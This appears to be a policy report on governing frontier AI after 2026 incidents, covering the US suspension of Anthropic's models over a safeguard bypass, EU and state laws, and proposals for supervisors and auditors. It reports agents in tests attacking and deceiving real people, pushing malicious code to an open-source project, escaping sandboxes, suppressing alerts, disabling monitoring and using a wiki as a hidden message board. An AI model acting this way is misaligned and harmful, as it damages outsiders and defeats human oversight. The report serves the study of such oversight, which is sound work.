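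Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that these safeguards were more effective than those of any earlier model, and that Fable was about as risky as models already on sale.

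On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

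Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

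Commerce did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department most likely relied on a 2018 export control law. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. The law was also poorly suited to the danger, because a ban on foreigners, even if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written, would have left an American criminal free to use the same bypass.

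### How much the company's judgement counted

Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had a stake in these results, but it also tested other companies' public models, so the government could have repeated the comparison.

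The company still gave in and trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also refuses a larger number of harmless programming requests. On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again. Four days later Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

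Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with the official testers, and computing power for the testers' research. It had strong reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government able to switch off its products (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

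Anthropic's own safety judgement therefore decided the launch but had very little influence three days later. The judgement of the government's testers may not have had much influence either. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the researchers thought highly of the safeguards that their own department had treated as a national security threat.

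Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. A developer has an interest in a lenient scale, so the government should not simply adopt this one. But a published scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first point.

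Later in June, after the restrictions on Anthropic, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. The former White House staffer who wrote it, and who had predicted compulsory licensing, argues that officials do not know what would satisfy them, so they will refuse any request for a general release. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases based on unspecified criteria.

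### What government testers know, and what they lack

Officials can know things about threats that no company or private evaluator knows. A developer can measure whether its model finds flaws in a type of industrial software, but an intelligence agency may know that a hostile state is already looking for those flaws. Even Hyperdimensional, which argues that private bodies should do most of the auditing, says the government knows most about foreign attempts to break into AI developers.

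Government testers also have nothing to sell, so CAISI and AISI, unlike Accenture, lose no revenue if a launch is delayed. They can still lose access to models, however, and CAISI also serves as the industry's main point of contact in government. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts that CAISI can be independent under those conditions.

Governments can have political interests, just as companies have commercial ones. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some observers suspected that the June directive was part of the same dispute. The later limits on GPT-5.6 count against that suspicion, but nobody outside the government can rule it out because the government has not published its reasons.

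Politics also drove out a CAISI director. Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. He had given up his shares in the company and moved across the country to take the post. Governments have good reason to worry about such ties, but they are hard to avoid in such a small field. Pay further limits the pool of candidates, since Haven put the salaries of leading AI researchers in industry at close to $1 million. CAISI's staff were also reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the period when officials were deciding what to do about Mythos.

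CAISI can get some expertise from outside. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls CAISSI. But outside expertise will not help much if the officials who restrict a model do not consult the people who tested it.

The NSA's role brings in people who understand hacking, but it has drawbacks. A developer cannot prepare for a classified test or show the public that it passed. Intelligence agencies also concentrate on national security, and Hatheway worries that they will neglect harms such as the loss of privacy. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The agency can still give useful advice, but these drawbacks are a reason to have it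 supply evidence about threats and leave the release decision to another official who can explain it in public.

### The British test that reached a real software project

To measure how well models can attack computer networks, AISI gives them a simulated network to break into. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, it ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

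On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. AISI warned GitHub, which hosts the project, and others affected, and published its account on August 4.

The report is unusually frank about the institute's own part. Several things contributed, and different organisations controlled them.

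| What contributed | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Open internet access | AISI, which allowed it deliberately |
| Misuse filters switched off | AISI, with the developers' permission |
| Some runs wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution | AISI, by mistake |
| No instruction to leave outsiders alone | AISI, which had not thought it necessary |
| No monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran | AISI |
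| A readiness to deceive and attack strangers to finish a task | Anthropic and OpenAI, which trained the models |

AISI says open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in such tests, and that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. But it says its mistakes do not fully explain what happened, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

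In its first response, quoted in Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate agents safely, which drew attention to the test more than to the model. By the end of August, the company said that both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its own containment. In October, it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

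AISI published a follow-up investigation the same month. Its staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. This weakens the most reassuring explanation, that the model was treating the scenario as a game. AISI had earlier found mixed evidence for that explanation.

### Who answers for the tester

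Unlike a resident inspector at a nuclear plant, who watches other people run the reactor, AISI's testers run the model themselves, with some of its safeguards off, so they take on part of an operator's responsibility. The maintainer of the software project had not agreed to any of this. The Record reports that this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised questions about liability, and the British case is the hardest because the tester was a public body.

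AISI set the conditions, discovered the problem, investigated it and wrote the report. It did this more openly than many companies would have. It also announced plans for an outside review by METR, though it was still negotiating the scope. METR, a small nonprofit, had a separate agreement to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, so it would be judging both AISI and the developer whose model caused most of the trouble.

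Because AISI is part of the government, ministers answer to Parliament for it. On September 4 the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan for an update on the summer's AI incidents (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Three days later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that it had asked for a meeting in July and that nobody had confirmed one until that week. Parliament can embarrass a minister, but a committee that waits almost two months for a meeting cannot provide quick oversight of a laboratory that runs dangerous tests every week.

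AISI has promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Before a test, it could also agree with the developer on who must contain the model, who warns outsiders if something goes wrong, and who compensates them. A separate public body should investigate serious accidents in testing, since neither the tester nor the developer can be neutral about them.

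### Britain's loss of access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting AISI test it first, though comparable US organisations got access. This was the first time the company had left the institute out, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. At the time, Anthropic gave no public reason for excluding AISI.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 four weeks after AISI's embarrassing report and offered it only to selected US organisations. American policy is at least as likely as resentment to explain AISI's exclusion. Later that month the White House's cyber office had reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). OpenAI, which had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release around the start of September,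 might now hold back its next model too. An institute without legal powers can lose access to models because of another government's decision, even if it has good relations with the developers.

Narayan has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out a law requiring tests before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there. Such a law would have covered Fable 5.1, which was released to the public. It would have been much harder to apply to Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, because Anthropic was not offering it to anyone in Britain.

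## What EU and US state laws require of developers, auditors and regulators

AISI and CAISI can test a model only when its developer agrees. The European Union has given its officials a legal right to examine the most advanced models, and three US states have passed laws that require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. All these laws leave the first assessment of a model to its developer, but they differ in who can check that assessment and who can act if it was wrong.

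### The EU's rules for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to do serious harm across the EU. A developer must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive body, when it knows it is building such a model. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission enforces the duties through its AI Office.

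According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the developers concerned have signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out how to meet the duties. Those that haven't signed may comply in other ways.

Under the code, the company tests its own model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model (quoted in Charnock et al.). The company does not need external testing if its model poses no more of the risk in question than a comparable model that has already gone through the full process, or if it started looking early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

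Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, since outside evaluators are scarce and would waste time retesting every small update. But because evaluators are scarce, the second exception could excuse many releases. A company also has little reason to search hard, because if it finds nobody, it can rely on its own tests. When it does find an evaluator, it uses the results in its decision but is not bound by them.

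### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the act lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. If that information is not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so under Article 92. Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

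In July 2026 the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which lets its officials request access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, including "all levels of access granted to employees". Altman promised private evaluators roughly the same access in September, but OpenAI had not delivered it by November. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so officials will not always get all of it.

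The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would show what Commission officials looked at. This solves a problem with embedded evaluators, whose hosts can use the logs to work out what the evaluators suspect.

The Commission appoints the outside experts and has to consider how independent they are. It checks whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture would have trouble passing this test for an evaluation of Anthropic. A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides. In contrast, OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who comes on site.

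Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. In an emergency, it can order the developer to keep a model off the market before it opens a case. It needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. Unlike the US order against Anthropic's models in June, such an order has to meet conditions set out in advance.

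An order of this kind would not affect a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, although the Commission could still ask for better safeguards. The act also has no equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors. The AI Office must send a written request stating its purpose and a deadline, so the developer knows what the office is interested in before officials see anything.

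How well the office uses these powers will depend on its staff. The Commission says it built up the necessary structures and skills before August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office can bring in outside experts, so it doesn't need a laboratory to match a developer's.

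### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, although the Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its legal powers only if those fail. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

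Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they do, as an episode in Germany shows. Between May 11 and July 2, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. Four outside researchers traced 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but would not say when.

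In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had been reporting incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruselas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on November 6 the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents they had had and which took place in Europe. Anthropic had missed an incident until it searched its records again for METR. Companies can report only the incidents they notice, so a reporting duty depends on how well they monitor their systems.

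The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the act exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed in October whether the act could cover these incidents at all, since they happened during tests. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument may be easier to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, than about the unreleased research model, but Sol powered only about 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If the exemption covers internal testing, the Commission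 will have little power over the tests in which the worst incidents so far occurred, despite its strong powers over the models companies sell.

### The common design of the state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws share a template. Large developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a major new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

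The laws also cover models that are never sold. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Illinois requires the published framework to address that risk, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Officials could learn from these disclosures about a danger like the one at OpenAI before it causes an incident, but only if the company has recognised the danger.

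These laws set few safety standards. Each developer writes its own framework and can face a penalty for not following it, so a company that makes strict, specific promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Competition may explain much of that, but penalties for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less.

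Only California's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can seek fines under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group said that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The group could not enforce the law itself. California does let employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, as WSGR Data Advisor notes.

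### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring a yearly audit by an independent firm. The requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The first audits are due from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first crosses that threshold.

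The developer hires the auditor. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, get all the materials it needs, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The software distributor Carahsoft adds in its summary of the law that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. If "financial interest" covers only shares and similar stakes, a consultancy that earns most of its AI income from a developer's products could still audit that developer.

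According to MS Law Group, auditors will examine whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are serious gaps. Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from requiring companies to describe their safety processes to requiring them to show that the processes work. The shift is real, but how much an audit achieves will still depend on what the company has promised.

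Suppose a company's framework requires staff to review every serious alert from the agent monitors within a day. An auditor can sample these alerts and check when staff opened each one. If half went unopened for a week, the company has broken its framework and the law. If the framework requires only that staff review alerts "promptly", a violation is much harder to establish. If it never mentions monitoring, the auditor can report a gap, but the company may not have broken any promise.

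Under SB 315, a summary and a redacted version of the audit report become public within 30 days and also go to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The lawyers' and vendors' accounts of SB 315 do not mention an unredacted copy for the state, so the auditor may know much more than the officials who have to act on its findings. The public will still learn more about AI developers than about banks, whose examination reports are secret.

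The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3% of annual revenue for any company. A large developer may well worry more about bad publicity, or about a customer who insists on a clean audit, than about the fine. A poor audit does not stop the developer from releasing a model.

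No other US state requires such audits. Virginia is studying a system of independent verifiers, and two members of Congress have drafted a bill to create one.

### One break-in under four laws

Suppose that in spring 2027 an AI company's agents escape from a test and break into another firm's computers, as OpenAI's did. They steal passwords and copy data, but nobody is hurt. By then all three state laws will be in force.

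| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report of a serious incident | AI Office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | State officials | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check before the incident | Evaluators hired by the company, with exceptions | None required | None required | None until 2028 |
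| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation |

The deadlines apply only to reportable incidents. KQED found that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. New York and Illinois borrowed many of California's definitions, so their 72-hour deadlines may not apply to a similar attack either.

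One argument for defining AI safety incidents narrowly is that agents often misbehave in small ways, and a state office that received thousands of reports might overlook the serious ones. But a law could include breaking into another company's computers, which is a crime when a person does it, without covering every minor fault. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, still considers it a strong law but says the work is unfinished.

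OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents in the EU, at least in part. The AI Office could now demand the transcripts from this new break-in, ask for access to the model and send its own experts. The Commission could fine the company just for refusing to cooperate, whatever it decided about the research exemption. These powers are the clearest improvement over the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI chose which dates the outsiders could examine.

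State officials would have to use their general powers. After the Hugging Face attack, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information. An attorney general can get a lot of evidence this way, but only after learning of an incident. The office may also have nobody who can interpret the transcripts.

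The Commission could order the company to keep the model off the European market if the danger were urgent enough. In the United States, an attorney general would have to persuade a judge to intervene. The federal government might act faster, as it did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack ended, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Bonta relied on older, more general laws because the state's AI law had not required a report. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

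A public nuisance is an activity that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public. Bonta says OpenAI's poorly secured tests put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. OpenAI had also assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, and in the unfair competition claim, Bonta argues that these assurances were deceptive.

Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and says it was one of 80 known incidents. The suit alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has found the same problem and that the state is singling it out. The company also cites the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

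OpenAI is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic's models also broke into companies. That does not excuse poor safeguards, but it makes a suit against one company an awkward way to set rules for an industry. If the state wins, a judge will have to decide how securely OpenAI must run its tests, and the order will not bind Anthropic or Google.

The possible remedies go well beyond those in SB 53. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) adds that the state is asking for better monitoring, secure testing environments and $2,500 for each violation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations.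 It would be $1.75 million if the court counted one for each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, but $2.5 billion if it counted one for each misled customer and there were, for example, a million of them.

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. Bonta cites the company's October statement that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later research report on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Using a company's own admissions is normal in a lawsuit, but it could discourage other developers from making any. When OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, only it and Anthropic had publicly admitted that models had escaped from tests. A broader reporting duty would reduce this problem because the law would require every developer to disclose such incidents.

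The suit could still uncover evidence that no audit or evaluator has, because lawyers for the state can question executives under oath and demand internal messages that OpenAI's invited evaluators can't read. They may also be able to establish who knew about the earlier escapes and how those people responded. But a court case can take years, and OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times before it ends.

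### Trade secrets and overlapping authorities

These laws all have to protect information that competitors or attackers could use. The states mainly let companies black out parts of what they publish. The EU lets officials read the confidential information but forbids the Commission to disclose it, except when the Commission needs it to prove that a company broke the law. The EU's approach is better for catching a company that uses a claim of secrecy to hide a safety problem, because an official can read the passage and judge the claim. But the public learns little from it, and still does not know when OpenAI reported the German incident.

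Developers may also challenge disclosure rules in court. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a separate California law that requires developers to describe their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A developer could make a similar trade-secrets argument against a state that demanded the full text of an audit.

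Several authorities can pursue the same incident. Besides California, Alabama and the Commission, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about Hugging Face, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Answering them all takes time from the people who understand the systems and could be fixing them. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law firm Skadden warns of a growing patchwork of state rules. The shared template reduces the burden, and Illinois has barred its cities and counties from adding their own AI rules, but a company may still have to describe one event to four governments under different definitions and deadlines.

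The overlap also has advantages. The Commission could demand an account of incidents that California's AI law did not cover, and a state can sue when the federal government chooses not to. But JPMorgan's supervisors missed a warning partly because two agencies coordinated poorly, and the AI authorities are on different continents and have different secrecy rules. These authorities could at least agree on a single incident form that a developer sends to all of them on the same day.

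Politics may also decide some of these cases. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. The Commission has not said whether the tension affects its timing.

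## Proposals for a public supervisor or for evaluators required by law

No American official has a standing right to inspect a frontier developer. CAISI does its testing by agreement with developers, and the state laws rely mostly on what companies disclose. Several proposals, most of them from 2026, would change this. Some would have civil servants do the checking and others would use private firms, but they differ most over what should happen when a checker finds something alarming and the company wants to continue.

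### A supervisor with a bank examiner's powers

Wills proposes that the law forbid companies to do certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on each developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could also demand internal documents, interview employees at any level and observe meetings. They could therefore learn about models that a company uses only internally, which a test before public release would miss.

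At first the supervisors would mainly pass good safety practices from one developer to the others. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

Wills wants supervisors to have this much discretion because detailed rules would soon be out of date and many of the gravest dangers are still speculative. Officials could watch closely now and impose requirements only as evidence appeared. Discretion also makes the system harder to game, since companies cannot prepare for new questions as easily as for tests they know are coming. However, companies cannot always tell in advance what the supervisor will want.

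Officials may also fail to use their discretion, as when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed while its supervisors were still preparing stronger action. A statute could reduce that danger by requiring the supervisor, within a fixed number of days after a serious finding, either to act or to tell the legislature why it has not.

### How many supervisors it would take

The New York Fed's figures allow a rough estimate of the staff a public supervisor of frontier AI developers would need. The Fed's teams for the largest firms averaged 12 people in 2014, and about nine specialists usually worked alongside each team. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier developers. Five teams of 21 come to 105 people. The total would be 85 if each team were the size of the Fed's smallest, or 150 if each were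 the size of its largest. Even the largest total is small compared with meat inspection, which had about 3,400 inspectors on slaughter lines alone.

Pay could make it expensive. If all 105 staff earned about $1 million a year, as leading AI researchers do in industry, their pay would total about $105 million a year. A draft bill in June 2026 would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year, for all its work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

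But most supervisors would not need to be leading researchers. Someone trained in auditing or computer security can find out whether staff opened an alert or who overruled a tester. If a third of the supervisors cost $1 million each and the rest cost $300,000 each, the total falls to $56 million, or about $11 million per developer. Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend at least seven times that $56 million each year on embedded evaluation.

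Finding the 35 people able to judge a training run would be harder than paying them. The outside teams known to have worked inside developers have had one to six members. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks METR is the closest to being able to do the whole job and that other evaluators are still far from it. But Britain's institute had more than 30 technical researchers about six months after it opened, so a government can assemble a group of this size.

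Wills thinks officials could make up for lower pay by offering specialists power over decisions. That offer would be less attractive if specialists could lose the job within days for political reasons, as CAISI's director did in 2026. A supervisor would also have to recruit mostly from the companies it oversees. Khan considers this almost unavoidable and therefore wants rules on cooling-off periods and on which cases former employees may handle.

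### Government examiners first, private verifiers later

The August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) borrows directly from the Federal Reserve. Each developer would have a standing team of government examiners who study its safety practices, while other officials test its models. The two groups would catch different failures. Testers can find that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did not react, and examiners can find that the company skipped a test.

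The government would also set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which the state laws mostly leave to each developer. Private verifiers could eventually help check that a company follows its framework, but only officials could decide whether the framework is good enough. This would close the gap that the Illinois audit leaves for companies with weak frameworks.

ARI expects officials to do all the examinations at first, because there is no healthy market of verifiers yet. Once there are enough accredited verifiers for a particular risk, such as hacking, the developer would choose one to work alongside the government's examiners. Later, each risk would have two verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government, and officials would still do some of the examinations themselves.

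Having the government assign one verifier is the most practical remedy proposed for developers shopping around for lenient verifiers. If the verifiers that companies choose keep finding fewer problems than the ones the government assigns, the regulator could investigate and withdraw accreditation from any that acted in bad faith. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer, although the cap could not be very low in a market with about five customers.

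In an emergency, a senior official could order a company to stop developing, using or selling a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court by the third day to keep its June restrictions on Anthropic's models in place for 18 days.

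ARI says the standards may change but must never leave the public with a smaller safety margin than before. That rule works for the thickness of a reactor lid, but it looks hard to apply to AI models because nobody can yet measure their safety margin. Officials might keep an outdated test because they could not prove that its replacement was at least as strict.

### Private auditors and levels of assurance

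*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes leaving most of the checking to private auditors, who would verify developers' safety claims and compare their practices with public standards. It also proposes four levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Its dozens of co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers had to hire auditors.

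| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the suggested baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at the company as a whole | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
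| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and all relevant systems, processes and risks covered | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The labels would be useful because calling a modest check an "audit" can make it sound thorough. The Hugging Face investigation would probably rank near the bottom, since OpenAI supplied nearly all the evidence. A law that required audits today could not achieve more than AAL-2, so the audits would still depend partly on the company's honesty.

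For the higher levels, auditors would need to study the model's internals, the training process, records of decisions and how the company divides its computing power. They would also interview staff. If some material is too sensitive to share with the whole team, a few auditors could read it on site, or an AI model could summarise it. AI summaries are risky, though, as mistakes by the analyst agents at OpenAI showed.

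Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. This suits AI much better than a yearly certificate would.

The developer would still decide what to release, and the auditor could not block a release. Pressure on the developer would have to come from customers, insurers, investors and, in some cases, regulators who receive the full report. Brundage and colleagues say auditing complements regulation and does not replace it.

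Khan questions whether a private market is necessary. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but officials could handle five developers. Government assessors could also start sooner, would not depend on the companies' fees and could use classified information. ARI answers that the work will grow as more companies, models and uses need checking. Both points are persuasive and favour starting with officials, then adding private firms if the workload requires it.

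### Embedded evaluators backed by the government

Anthropic has asked for stronger rules over time. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Developers would have six months to do so after the rules took effect, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under the proposal, the government could also block the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

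On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, these evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees and would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test the models. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could block a model's training, internal use or release after a set administrative procedure.

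Amodei also wants developers to be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and officials could extend the wait. This would give embedded evaluators time to finish an assessment before the company moves on, which they lacked in 2026. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

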